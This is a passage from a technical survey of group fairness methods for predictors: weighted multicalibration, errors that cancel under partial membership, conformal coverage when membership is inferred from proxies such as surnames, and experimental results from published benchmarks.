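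The algorithm that corrects one group at a time needs only a small adjustment, which is to shift each person's score in proportion to their weight. Take the people with score v and add η w(i) to each score. Their total squared error falls by

2η Σ w(i) (y(i) − v) − η² Σ w(i)².

The best choice is η = Σ w(i) (y(i) − v) / Σ w(i)², for which the fall equals

[Σ w(i) (y(i) − v)]² / Σ w(i)².

Since no weight exceeds 1, the denominator is at most N, the size of the population. If the weighted error, divided by N, is at least α, the average squared error therefore falls by at least α². This is the same minimum as before, so the limit of 1/(4α²) corrections still applies. With weights of 0 and 1, η is simply the gap between the members' average outcome and v. (Fractional weights can split one score into many, so in practice a developer would round the new scores to a fine grid.)

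For example, suppose 100 full members and 100 half members all have a score of 0.30, and their outcome rates are 0.40 and 0.35. The weighted sum of errors is 100 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 12.5, and the sum of squared weights is 125, so η is 0.10. The correction adds 0.10 to the full members' scores and 0.05 to the half members' scores, so both now match their outcome rates. The correction is exact here because the half members' error was half that of the full members.

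Quantile regression needs no change, and a half member receives half of the group's term. In the earlier hospital example, the terms were 3.52 days for everyone and 4.32 for people over 65. If the hospital had used a gradual transition into old age and obtained the same terms, a man with a weight of 0.5 would have a threshold of 3.52 + 2.16 = 5.68 days. The earlier argument about the pinball loss holds for any weights, so the fit makes the group's weighted coverage 90 percent.

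In *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) prove that a single fit of this kind generalises to new people, even when the weights depend on the outcome as well as on recorded characteristics. Their margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration examples, so halving it takes four times as much data, rather than the 16 times needed under the earlier bound for the batch method. They also divide the margin by the group's average weight in the population rather than its share. If 1 percent of people are full members and 2 percent are half members, the average weight is 2 percent.

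Tolerances also protect people with low weights less. Suppose a tenth of the population has weight w in a group, and everyone else's scores are exactly right. With a multiaccuracy tolerance of 0.01, the average error for these people can be as large as 0.01/(0.1 × w). That is 0.10 for full members, 0.20 for half members and 1.00 for people with a weight of 0.1, who therefore have no protection. A large group of people with low weights gets only as much protection as a smaller group of full members.

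### Errors that cancel between full and partial members

A weighted guarantee can hold exactly while every score in the group is wrong. Suppose 100 full members and 200 half members all have a score of 0.30. The outcome rate is 0.40 among the full members, whose scores are 0.10 too low, and 0.20 among the half members, whose scores are 0.10 too high. The weighted sum of errors is

100 × (−0.10) + 200 × 0.5 × 0.10 = −10 + 10 = 0.

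The correction algorithm changes nothing. Checking each score value separately does not help, because everyone has the same score. If half members and full members had different scores, a multicalibration check would detect both errors, but a multiaccuracy check would still miss them.

Checking the other group that the half members belong to does not help either. If we add 100 full members of that group, also with a score of 0.30 and an outcome rate of 0.40, each group's weighted error is zero, as is the average error in the whole population of 400, yet all 400 scores are off by 0.10. An ordinary linear regression of the outcome on ancestry share would produce these scores. The best-fitting straight line is flat because the two unmixed groups have the same outcome rate and only the people in between differ.

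The same thing happens with coverage. If the prediction sets cover 80 percent of the full members and 100 percent of the half members, weighted coverage is (80 + 100)/200, or 90 percent. The full members then have twice the guaranteed error rate, while the half members get sets that are probably wider than necessary.

### Four ways of counting partial members

An analyst who audits these scores has to decide how to count the half members. If each of them counts with weight u, the average error in the group is

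(−10 + 20u) / (100 + 200u).

Three common rules correspond to different values of u, and the fourth gives the half members a group of their own.

| Counting rule | Weight of a half member | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional weights | 0.5 | 0 |
| Count every partial member in full | 1 | +0.033 |
| Count only full members | 0 | −0.10 |
| Separate mixed category | Own group | −0.10 for full members, +0.10 for mixed members |

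With a tolerance of 0.05 for the average error, the same scores for the same people pass under the first two rules and fail under the other two. Census agencies face a similar choice when they count multiracial people.

Fractional weights let errors cancel between full and partial members, so two half members whose scores are too high offset one full member whose score is too low by the same amount. This is easiest to defend when the weight is a probability. The 200 half members then include about 100 actual members, who form a real group of about 200 people with the 100 full members. The weighted average error of zero estimates the average error in that group, provided that the actual members' errors are typical of the 200 half members. When the weight is a share of ancestry, no such group exists. The calculation averages over units of ancestry instead of people, and it can hide errors for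 both full and half members.

Counting every partial member in full suits a group in which any membership matters, for example when people are treated as members if they are visibly part of the group. Its weakness is that partial members can outnumber full ones. In the example, a developer who saw an error of +0.033 would lower everyone's score by 0.033, which would reduce the half members' error to 0.067 but increase the full members' error from 0.10 to 0.133.

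Counting only full members gives the correct figure for them. This approach is reasonable if partial members' circumstances have little to do with the group, but it leaves partial members out of the audit. If the developer then raised the scores of all full and partial members by 0.10, the full members' scores would be right and the half members' scores would be 0.20 too high.

A separate mixed category is the only one of the four rules that reveals both errors. But it treats mixed people as one group, though a person with one grandparent from the group may have little in common with a person who has three. If the scores were 0.30 too high for 100 of the mixed members and 0.10 too low for the other 100, the category's average error would still be +0.10. A separate category also removes mixed people from the groups they belong to, which makes those groups smaller and may not match how mixed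 people see themselves.

The separate category seems the best of the four for finding errors when a weight is a share or a degree and there are enough mixed members to measure. An analyst can also use several rules together, because a group family may contain overlapping groups.

### Repairs and their cost in data

One repair is to add groups defined by a minimum weight, such as everyone with a weight of at least 0.5 and everyone with a weight of 1. These are ordinary groups, so all the earlier methods apply. In the example, their average errors are +0.033 and −0.10. If both errors were zero, the half members' error would also be zero, because the half members are the people in the larger group who are not in the smaller one. If each group's error, measured as a share of the population, is at most α, the error of the people in between is at most 2α.

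An analyst might extend this idea by treating finer weight bands as separate groups (up to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on), so that errors in one band don't cancel those in another. A less demanding option is to add the squared weight as another group weight, much as low-degree multicalibration adds powers of the score. In the example, this gives −10 + 200 × 0.25 × 0.10 = −5, which reveals the problem. Without splitting the data, the squared weight can detect when people in the middle of the scale differ from those at the ends, but it can still miss more irregular patterns.

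Adding groups adds little difficulty in itself, but each band has few people, which makes its errors harder to measure. The table gives the standard error of a measured outcome rate, assuming that the score of 0.30 is right for everyone.

| People in the average | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All 300, counted in full | 0.026 |
| All 300, with fractional weights | 0.028 |
| The 200 half members | 0.032 |
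| The 100 full members | 0.046 |
| A band of 50 partial members | 0.065 |

The main statistical argument for fractional weights is that they use everyone's data, which in this example makes the weighted average about as precise as a plain average over 267 people. In a band of 50 people, an error of 0.10 is only one and a half standard errors, so an auditor could not reliably distinguish it from chance.

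If a group is split into five equal bands, it takes five times as much data for each band to have as many people as the whole group had. But under the worst-case guarantee for multicalibration, giving each band the same protection as the whole group requires a tolerance ε five times smaller, so the leading term in the number of examples needed, 1/ε³, grows 125-fold.

With 12 groups and 10,000 calibration examples, the method of Gibbs and colleagues exceeds its coverage target by at most 2.4 percentage points in a group with 5 percent of the population. If the developer replaces that group with five bands of 1 percent each, there are 16 groups, and the limit for each band rises to 16 points. That limit is useless for a target of 90 percent, because coverage cannot exceed 100 percent. Restoring the limit of 2.4 points would take about 67,000 calibration examples.

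Mixed ancestry creates many combinations even with few groups. Suppose there are five ancestry groups, and each person has a share in one or more of them.

| Shares recorded in | Generation consulted | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units | None, one group per person | 5 |
| Halves | Parents | 15 |
| Quarters | Grandparents | 70 |
| Eighths | Great-grandparents | 495 |

A thousand calibration examples average about 14 per combination at the level of grandparents, but most people are likely to fall into a few common combinations. The number of combinations also affects the ε⁻² rate that *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* gives for a fixed number of groups, because that rate relies on a limited number of cells. If weights can take any value between 0 and 1, there may be no such limit, and a developer who wants to use the argument must first round the weights.

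### Why the scale of the weights needs a reason

The formula also shows how much the average error depends on the weight given to half members. If an analyst squared every weight, half members would have a weight of 0.25 and the average error would be −0.033. With square roots, their weight would be about 0.71 and the average error +0.017. All three scales put people in the same order and have the same full members and nonmembers, but a developer would raise the scores under one scale, lower them under another and leave them unchanged under the original.

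Multiplying every weight in a group by the same constant leaves the averages unchanged but changes the permitted error. Halving all the weights halves the error that the developer compares with the tolerance, so the permitted error doubles.

A membership weight that is a probability has a natural scale. A weight of 0.5 is right if half of the people who receive it are members, which can in principle be checked. Squaring the weights would make them wrong, because these people would then receive 0.25 although half of them are members.

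A person's weight in a group depends on what the analyst counts. Someone with one grandparent from the group has a weight of 0.25 by genealogy and might have a somewhat different weight by DNA. If she ticks two boxes on a form and the analyst divides her equally between them, her weight is 0.5. Each figure can be correct for its own purpose, so the analyst has to explain why the chosen measure suits the prediction. DNA may be relevant to a genetic disorder, but it is hard to see why it should set the weights in an audit of loan decisions.

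A particular numerical scale is hardest to justify for degrees of membership. We can often say that one person is more disabled than another, but not that the second is half as disabled as the first. Membership in the group "old" could rise from zero at age 60 to full at 70, or from zero at 50 to full at 80, and the two scales would give many people different weights. There is also disagreement about who may choose the scale.

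Groups defined by a minimum weight avoid much of this problem because they depend only on how people are ranked by weight. If the family contains such a group for every possible cut-off, any rescaling that preserves the ranking produces the same groups. Keeping the error in each of these groups within the tolerance also keeps the weighted error within it. This is because a person's weight w(i) equals the proportion of cut-offs between 0 and 1 that they reach, which makes the weighted error an average of the errors in these groups. In the example, the sum of errors is +10 for every cut-off up to 0.5 and −10 for every higher one, so the average is zero. When membership is a matter of degree, a few well-chosen cut-offs seem easier to justify than a single numerical scale, as long as the groups above and between them are not too small.

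### No guarantee for an individual

None of these versions guarantees anything for an individual, even a full member, so a person with a weight of 0.5 does not have half of a full member's protection. In the coverage example, the group's 90 percent coverage held even though full members had 80 percent coverage and half members had 100 percent. Coverage could vary just as much among the half members.

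Adding more weight functions narrows the set of people over whom errors can cancel, but cannot narrow it to a single person. Gibbs and colleagues show that 90 percent coverage for every exact combination of characteristics is equivalent to 90 percent weighted coverage for every possible weight function, so the earlier impossibility theorem also applies to a guarantee for all weight functions at once. Individual calibration is generally impossible too, although Gopalan and colleagues cite work that achieves some individual guarantees in special settings by hedging or randomising predictions.

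## Theory: guarantees when membership is inferred

When a membership weight of 0.5 is a probability, the person is either in the group or outside it, but the records do not show which. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, note that US lenders generally may not collect the race of applicants for credit cards or car loans, and that health plans lack it for most of their patients. To check a score for such groups, an analyst needs a proxy, an estimate of membership made from other data such as surname and address. Whether a guarantee for the estimated group also holds for the real one depends on the information used in the estimate.

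### Weighting people by their probability of membership

If the records showed who belonged to the group, its average error would be

Σ z(i) (y(i) − p(i)) / Σ z(i),

where z(i) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Now replace z(i) with w(i), the share of members among all people who have the same features (recorded characteristics) and the same outcome as person i. The result stays the same. People who share features and outcome also share the error y(i) − p(i), so it only matters how many of them are members, and their weights add up to exactly that number.

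For example, suppose 200 people have identical features and a score of 0.5. Half of them belong to a group. The outcome rate is 0.7 among members and 0.3 among the others, so 70 members and 30 others have the outcome.

| | People | Members | Outcome minus score | Weight from features alone | Weight from features and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 100 | 70 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
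| Do not have it | 100 | 30 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With weights from features alone, the sum is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so the score appears right for the group. With weights that also use the outcome, the sum is 100 × 0.7 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 20. Dividing by the total weight of 100 gives 0.2, which is the true error: the members' outcome rate of 0.7 minus their score of 0.5.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived a formula for the error missed when weights are based on features alone. For people with the same features, the formula takes the share who are members and have the outcome, and subtracts the share expected if membership and outcome were unrelated. It then averages this difference over the population and divides by the group's share of the population. Here the result is (0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2, which is the whole error.

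Weighting people by their probability of membership given their features yields the correct average outcome for a group if membership and outcome are independent among people with the same features. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* that this always holds when the features determine the outcome. It also holds for anything an algorithm computes from the features, such as a decision to approve a loan. A regulator can therefore measure a group's approval rate with weights from features alone, as long as the weights use every feature the algorithm uses. Calibration is harder to check because it compares scores with what later happens to people, which features rarely determine.

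Finding the error is not enough to fix it. All 200 people have the same features, so a score based on those features must be the same for everyone, but calibration requires 0.7 for members and 0.3 for the others. A score of 0.5 is off by 0.2 for both groups, and any other score increases the error for one of them. The developer would need a feature that helps separate the two groups' risks, or would have to use membership itself, which US law forbids in consumer lending when the group is defined by race.

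### Coverage when membership is missing

*Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) describes a similar goal for prediction sets, a version of equalized coverage that requires equal coverage across a sensitive attribute the sets may not use. Here too, weights based on features alone can hide a coverage gap. Suppose a rule for the same 200 people always includes "yes" in the prediction set and adds "no" with probability 0.8.

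| | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Members | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 94% |
| Others | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86% |
| Everyone | 90% |

Weighting everyone by 0.5 would give an estimated coverage of 90 percent for both groups, while weights that also use the outcome give the correct 94 and 86 percent. Unlike the calibration error, this gap in coverage can be closed without knowing who belongs to the group. Including each of the two outcomes in the prediction set with probability 0.9 gives both groups 90 percent coverage. These sets are uninformative, but so are the features in this example, since half of the people who share them have the outcome.

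Kandinsky conformal prediction, the method of Bairaktari and colleagues, achieves this by letting the threshold depend on the candidate outcome. For person i and a possible outcome y, the threshold is

t(i, y) = Σ_g λ_g w_g(i, y),

where w_g(i, y) is the probability that someone with person i's features and outcome y belongs to group g. The simpler of its two algorithms fits the terms λ_g once.

1. For each calibration example, compute the membership probabilities from its features and its true outcome.
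2. Fit the terms λ_g by quantile regression on the misfit scores. If many scores are tied, add a little random noise to them first.
3. For a new person, go through the possible outcomes one by one. Compute the membership probabilities she would have if that outcome were the true one, and use them to calculate the threshold.
4. Put the outcome into her prediction set if its misfit is no larger than its threshold.

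As with ordinary group terms, the fit brings each group's weighted coverage to about 90 percent. Because the weights use the outcome, this is also the real group's coverage. In the example, the threshold is 0.7λ₁ + 0.3λ₂ for "yes" and 0.3λ₁ + 0.7λ₂ for "no". Adjusting λ₁ and λ₂ can produce any pair of thresholds, so the fit covers 90 percent of the people with each outcome, and therefore 90 percent of each group.

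The other algorithm extends the refitting method of Gibbs and colleagues to these weights. A simple implementation would need a million regressions for 10,000 patients and 100 possible diagnoses.

For the algorithm that fits once, Bairaktari and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, coverage in group g differs from a 90 percent target by at most

(1 / P(g)) × [ C √(|G| / n) + |G| / n + 0.9 √(2 ln(4/δ) / n) ],

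where P(g) is the group's share of the population, |G| the number of groups, n the number of calibration examples and C a constant that they leave unspecified. With 12 groups, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second and third terms add up to 0.028. Even without the first term, the margin is 5.6 percentage points for a group that makes up half of the population and 56 points for a group of 5 percent. It would take more than a million examples to reduce the smaller group's margin to 5 points. For refitting, the smaller group's margin is the same 2.4 points as in Gibbs and colleagues' method, but only on average over possible calibration samples.

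Both guarantees assume that the membership probabilities are known exactly. If they are off by one percentage point on average across the population, the true coverage of a 5 percent group could be as low as 72 percent even when its weighted coverage is exactly 90 percent. This would happen if all the errors were underestimates for people whose prediction sets miss the true outcome. The group's estimated weight would then be 0.04 instead of 0.05, so its true coverage would be 0.9 × 0.04 / 0.05, or 72 percent.

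Bairaktari and colleagues show that a developer can estimate membership probabilities without using every feature, as long as the estimates use whatever determines the misfit score. If the misfit score depends only on the predictor's output and the outcome, the developer only needs to know the proportion of members at each combination of the two. The same simplification works for calibration, because the error y − p depends only on the output p and the outcome y.

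### Two datasets that cannot be joined

Estimating these probabilities directly requires data that record features, outcomes and membership for the same people. Analysts often have two separate datasets instead. For example, a lender knows its customers' surnames, addresses and repayments, and the census shows how race relates to surnames and addresses. Kallus and colleagues prove that such data are generally not enough to determine the difference between two groups' outcome rates, however many records there are. Without further assumptions, the only exception is when the information common to both datasets determines either membership or the outcome for practically everyone.

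In the example, the lender knows that half of the 200 people have the outcome, and the census shows that half are members. The members could be exactly the people with the outcome or exactly those without it, so their outcome rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

More informative proxies narrow this range. Suppose 100 of the people have surnames common in the group, and 90 of them are members. Of the other 100, 10 are members. The outcome rate is still 70 percent for members and 30 percent for everyone else, whatever their surname. It is therefore 66 percent among people with the common surnames and 34 percent among the rest.

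| | Members | People with the outcome | Possible number who are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with common surnames | 90 | 66 | 56 to 66 |
| 100 people with other surnames | 10 | 34 | 0 to 10 |
| All 200 people | 100 | 100 | 56 to 76 |

At least 56 people in the first row must be members who had the outcome, because 90 + 66 exceeds 100 by 56. The members' outcome rate is therefore between 56 and 76 percent, and the rate for everyone else is between 24 and 44 percent. The gap between the groups is between 12 and 52 percentage points, so the analyst can be sure there is a gap but cannot tell that it is 40 points. Kallus and colleagues give formulas for such ranges and show that the ranges cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. In their applications, the ranges were wide for mortgage lending, with location and income as proxies, but narrow for doses of the blood thinner warfarin,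 where genetic data predicted race well.

### Estimates that give a single number

Analysts often want one figure for the gap instead of a range. To get one from membership probabilities, they commonly turn each probability into a yes-or-no label and compare the labelled groups, weight people by the probabilities, or fit a linear regression of the outcome on the probabilities. The table shows all three methods applied to the surname example and to an example from Chen and colleagues. In Chen and colleagues' example, 100 people live in a rich neighbourhood, 70 of them from an advantaged group, and a lender approves them all. Another 100 live in a poor neighbourhood, 30 of them from the advantaged group, and the lender rejects them all.

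| | Surname example | Neighbourhood example |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40 points | 40 points |
| Yes-or-no labels | 32 points | 100 points |
| Weights from features alone | 26 points | 40 points |
| Linear regression | 40 points | 250 points |

The labels overstate the gap between neighbourhoods because they count the 30 disadvantaged people who got loans as advantaged, and the 30 advantaged people who were refused as disadvantaged. In the surname example, the mislabelled people make the two groups look more alike. Chen and colleagues show that the bias of yes-or-no labels can go in either direction and depends on the cut-off. In about 17 million US mortgage applications, with the racial makeup of each census tract as the only proxy, labels overstated the gaps in loan approval for black and Hispanic applicants, especially at higher cut-offs, while weights understated them.

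Weighting is correct in the neighbourhood example because the lender looks only at the neighbourhood, so group membership makes no further difference. Regression is correct in the surname example because surnames are related to the outcome only through membership. When the outcome depends directly on the neighbourhood, regression attributes the whole difference between neighbourhoods to race and returns an impossible 250 points.

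In most real data, neither assumption will hold exactly. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, prove that the true gap often lies between the two estimates. Weighting gives a lower limit and regression an upper one if, on average, the outcome is positively related to membership among people with the same estimated probability, and to the estimated probability within each group. If both relations are negative, the limits swap. An analyst can check the signs on a small subset of people whose membership is known, although a very small subset might give the wrong sign. This seems the most practical of these approaches, since it needs far fewer labels than estimating each group's outcomes directly.

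McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) present a method in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that needs no membership labels but relies on a stronger assumption. Among people of the same race who live in the same area and share the other recorded characteristics, surname must not help predict the outcome. They tested the method on voters in North Carolina, where race is on record. The true gap in Democratic registration between white and black voters was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing estimator gave 24.1 points, and their method gave 48.5.

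Their method also produces membership probabilities that take the outcome into account, which are the weights that the identity at the start of this section requires. In the surname example, Bayes' rule gives these values:

| | Probability from surname | If the person has the outcome | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common surname | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Other surname | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Weighting people by the last two columns recovers the members' true outcome rate of 70 percent. The method would fail if a lender discriminated by name, because surname would then affect the outcome directly. Broad racial categories can also break the assumption. As McCartan and colleagues point out, an Asian American called Gupta is likely to have a higher income than other Asian Americans, so surname still predicts income among people of the same race.

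Addresses cause a similar problem for regression, since where people live can affect whether they get a loan. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) therefore recommends estimating race from surnames alone. This makes estimates of the racial gap in approval noisier, but they still approach the true gap as the data grow, provided that surname has no direct link to approval and the estimated race probabilities are correct for the people who apply.

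### Bounds that need only the proxy's error rate

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, ask what an analyst can conclude from a yes-or-no proxy without any such assumptions. The analyst knows only err, the share of the population that the proxy puts on the wrong side of the group's boundary, and MSE, the predictor's mean squared error. They prove that

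true error ≤ proxy error + min(err, √(MSE × err)),

where "true error" is the multiaccuracy or multicalibration error for the real group, "proxy error" is the same quantity for the group as labelled by the proxy, and both are multiplied by group size, as in the earlier formulas.

The two errors can differ only because of mislabelled people. Each mislabelled person can change the total by at most 1, so the difference is at most err. If the predictor is usually close to the outcome, the mislabelled people cannot all have large errors, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the difference to √(MSE × err). This limit is smaller than err only when MSE is below err, which mostly happens when the outcome is rare or easy to predict.

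For example, suppose the proxy mislabels 4 percent of people, the predictor's MSE is 0.16 and the proxy error is 0.01. The bound adds the smaller of 0.04 and √(0.16 × 0.04) = 0.08 to the proxy error, so the true error is at most 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Dividing this by the group's share of the population gives a bound on the average error per member.

| Group's share of population | Largest possible average error |
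|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 1.00 |

For the 5 percent group, the bound is uninformative, because no average error can exceed 1. A much better predictor, with an MSE of 0.01, would lower the limit only to 0.60. The proxy's error rate of 4 percent is only slightly below the 5 percent it would have if it labeled nobody as a member of this group. In one of the datasets that Bharti and colleagues use, the proxy for black women mislabels 2.7 percent of people. For a group of 5 percent, that error rate alone would allow an average error of 0.54 if the predictor's MSE were at least 0.027.

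The bound is also looser than necessary when more is known about the proxy. In the surname example, labelling people by surname gives an err of 0.1 and a proxy error of 0.08, so the bound allows the members' average error to be as large as (0.1 + 0.08) / 0.5 = 0.36. The ranges of Kallus and colleagues limit it to 0.26, and the true value is 0.20. But an analyst can compute the simpler bound from a few summary figures.

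Bharti and colleagues also use the bound to improve predictors. A developer cannot change the proxy's error rate, err, but can multicalibrate the predictor for the proxy groups, which lowers its calibration error on those groups and usually its MSE. The bound provably cannot rise if the new predictor's MSE is no higher than the old one's and its largest calibration error on the proxy groups is below the old predictor's smallest. Because this limits only the worst case, the calibration error for the real group may still rise. Even when calibration on the proxy groups is perfect, the term min(err, √(MSE × err)) remains in the bound, so a small group may have no meaningful guarantee.

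Diana and colleagues show that a proxy can mislabel many individuals and still measure a group's error rate correctly, provided its estimates average out correctly over the whole population and among the people whom a classifier gets wrong. They train proxies to satisfy this for a whole class of classifiers, which amounts to making the proxy multiaccurate. The training data must record membership, but developers who later use the proxy do not need to know anyone's group. The features must still carry enough information. In the first example, a classifier that predicts "yes" for all 200 people is wrong about the 100 who do not have the outcome, 30 of whom are members. A proxy based on the features gives everyone the same value, so it cannot average 0.5 in the whole population and 0.3 among those 100.

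## Experiments on datasets

Most of the theory concerns worst cases, so it is little help in estimating how often an ordinary predictor fails a group. Researchers have measured this on public datasets that record people's race, sex or age. They train a model, correct it for a list of groups, and measure the error in each group on held-out records.

### When ordinary training is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of multicalibration algorithms in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, with more than 45,000 runs on nine datasets. Five datasets were tables of records about people (income, credit card default, mortgages, bank marketing and medical visits), two were text and two were images. For each dataset, they defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as seniors, multiracial people and black women, and left out groups that made up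 less than 0.5 percent of the data.

The main measure is the calibration error of the worst group, smoothed over neighbouring scores instead of computed in bins. The table shows this error on the medical data for three correction methods: the 2018 algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a family of game-based algorithms, and isotonic regression, an older method that ignores groups and adjusts everyone's scores with a single rising curve.

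| Model | Uncorrected | 2018 algorithm | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

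The models in the first three rows were already fairly well calibrated, and neither multicalibration method improved them significantly. The other three were poorly calibrated overall and improved a lot. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of the same improvement without using any information about groups.

The 2018 algorithm has the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5 percent, in every row, probably because the best setting used all the training data for the correction and left none for the model. About 17 percent of people in this dataset have the outcome, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 83 percent of the time. The uncorrected neural network was right 86.4 percent of the time. The correction therefore seems to have lowered the worst group's error for the weak models by discarding most of what they could predict.

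On the income, credit and marketing data, the well-calibrated models gained at most 0.01. On the mortgage data, however, even neural networks, random forests and logistic regression gained 0.03 to 0.07. Hansen and colleagues think this is because the uncorrected models were less well calibrated there.

These gains require holding back training data. For the neural network on the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when 40 percent of the training data went to the correction, but accuracy was highest at 10 percent. Using 40 percent instead of 10 reduced accuracy by about 2 percent. Using the same records for training and correction avoids this trade-off, but it usually brought no benefit, and on the credit data it often raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1. The algorithms were also sensitive to their settings, and testing settings for one model could take hours.

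Correction was more useful for images and text, where the datasets were larger. The 2018 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that looks for cancer in tissue images. But in detecting toxic online comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression reached 0.032. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying simple methods like isotonic regression first. The developer still has to check the result in each group, since simple methods can also increase the error. In one comparison by Guy and colleagues, isotonic regression lowered the multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, but Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, raised it to 0.41.

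### Larger datasets and newer methods

Gains were much larger in a later benchmark. *MCGrad* (2025) presents a boosting method, which Meta now uses, that looks for miscalibrated groups without needing a list of them. The benchmark has 11 datasets of 11,000 to 3.2 million records, and every method starts from the same logistic regression. The table shows how much each method reduced multicalibration error on average, first for the groups that Hansen and colleagues had defined and then for a large collection of groups generated from all the features.

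| Method | Listed groups | Generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56% |
| Discretization-free multicalibration | 51% | 12% |
| 2018 algorithm | 36% | 1% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 10% |

The middle two methods receive the list of groups and protect those groups far better than other groups. MCGrad did about equally well on both collections. It was also faster because it doesn't check groups one by one. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the 2018 algorithm.

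These percentages conflict less with the earlier results than they seem to. The benchmark uses the noise-adjusted measure of Guy and colleagues, which gives the same bias a higher score in a larger dataset because chance can explain less of it. On the medical and credit data, where Hansen and colleagues had found little to correct, MCGrad reduced the error by only 3 and 4 percent. Its largest reduction, 93 percent, came on employment data with 3.2 million records. MCGrad can therefore remove errors that are detectable only in large datasets, though some may be too small to affect a decision.

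*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), which introduced the second method in the table, reports a similar pattern. On one dataset the uncorrected model's error was already low, leaving little room for improvement, but on the others the corrected models had lower error.

### Many small groups

Neither Hansen and colleagues' tests nor the listed groups in the MCGrad benchmark include very small groups. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, used up to 81 groups at once, defined by race, disability or both. As many as 55 of these groups each made up 0.25 percent of the population or less. The study predicted employment and income for the ten most populous US states in each of four years, giving 80 tasks.

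Halevy and colleagues asked whether developers could avoid holding back data by using mixup, a training method that replaces real examples with weighted averages of pairs. A new example might be 70 percent one person and 30 percent another, in both features and outcome. They also combined mixup with the 2018 algorithm, for which they held back a quarter of the training data. The best result was an improvement of 14.22 percent.

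That figure is the average of the percentage increase in balanced accuracy and the percentage decrease in the worst group's calibration error, both compared with an ordinary neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among people with the outcome and the accuracy among people without it. It fell under every method, by at most 1.25 percent, so the worst group's error must have fallen by 28 to 30 percent. The table shows the combined figure for several families of groups.

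| Task and groups | Mixup alone | 2018 algorithm alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, larger racial groups and disability | 1.30 | 9.97 | 14.22 |
| Employment, all groups | 2.89 | 8.31 | 10.36 |
| Employment, small racial groups and disability | 2.56 | 7.89 | 9.23 |
| Income, disabled people only | 3.20 | −17.82 | −11.37 |
| Employment, disabled people only | −23.20 | −15.28 | −29.27 |

Most of the 14.22 percent comes from the 2018 algorithm, so mixup is useful alongside that algorithm but a poor replacement for it. When disabled people were the only group, the combination raised their calibration error by about 58 percent, as the last row shows. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network was already better calibrated for this large and varied group than for small racial groups, and that a fixed adjustment for all its members did not suit them. Fair Mixup, a version of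 mixup designed to reduce unfairness, helped only in the employment task with disabled people as the single group.

The smallest group in each dataset had about 30 members on average. The error measure takes the largest gap between scores and outcomes in any group and score range, however few people are in it. If a range contains one person with a score of 0.63, the gap is at least 0.37, because the outcome is either 0 or 1. Averaging over 40 datasets and ten repetitions makes the comparison between methods steadier, but the error estimates for such small groups are still unreliable.

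### Tests with group membership hidden

Bairaktari and colleagues tested Kandinsky conformal prediction on personal incomes in 31 US states. They hid each person's state from the prediction method and estimated it from the other data. They used 10,000 people from each state for training, 4,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing, and reshuffled the calibration and test sets 100 times.

Averaged over the states, coverage under their method was closer to the target than under split conformal prediction or the widest-set rule. It stayed about as close when they increased the number of states, though the prediction sets grew. Their method also had the smallest gap between the best- and worst-covered states, but the gap widened for every method as states were added. Estimating the state from only the model's prediction and the income gave slightly better coverage than using all the features,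 because the simpler estimate was easier to learn. The states do not overlap, so this experiment tests uncertain membership but not overlapping groups.

The other experiment, on the online comments mentioned above, does have overlap. Its 16 groups are defined by the identity a comment mentions (a gender, religion, race or sexual orientation) and by whether the comment is toxic. With an average of 250 calibration examples per group, the best method was a simpler one that ignores identities and sets one threshold for toxic comments and another for the rest. Above 500 examples per group, the Kandinsky method was better, and the simpler one stopped improving because two thresholds cannot fit 16 groups. Even with an average of 4,000 examples per group, the Kandinsky method was most accurate for groups with more than 2,000. A developer with a few hundred examples per group should probably start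 with the simpler method.

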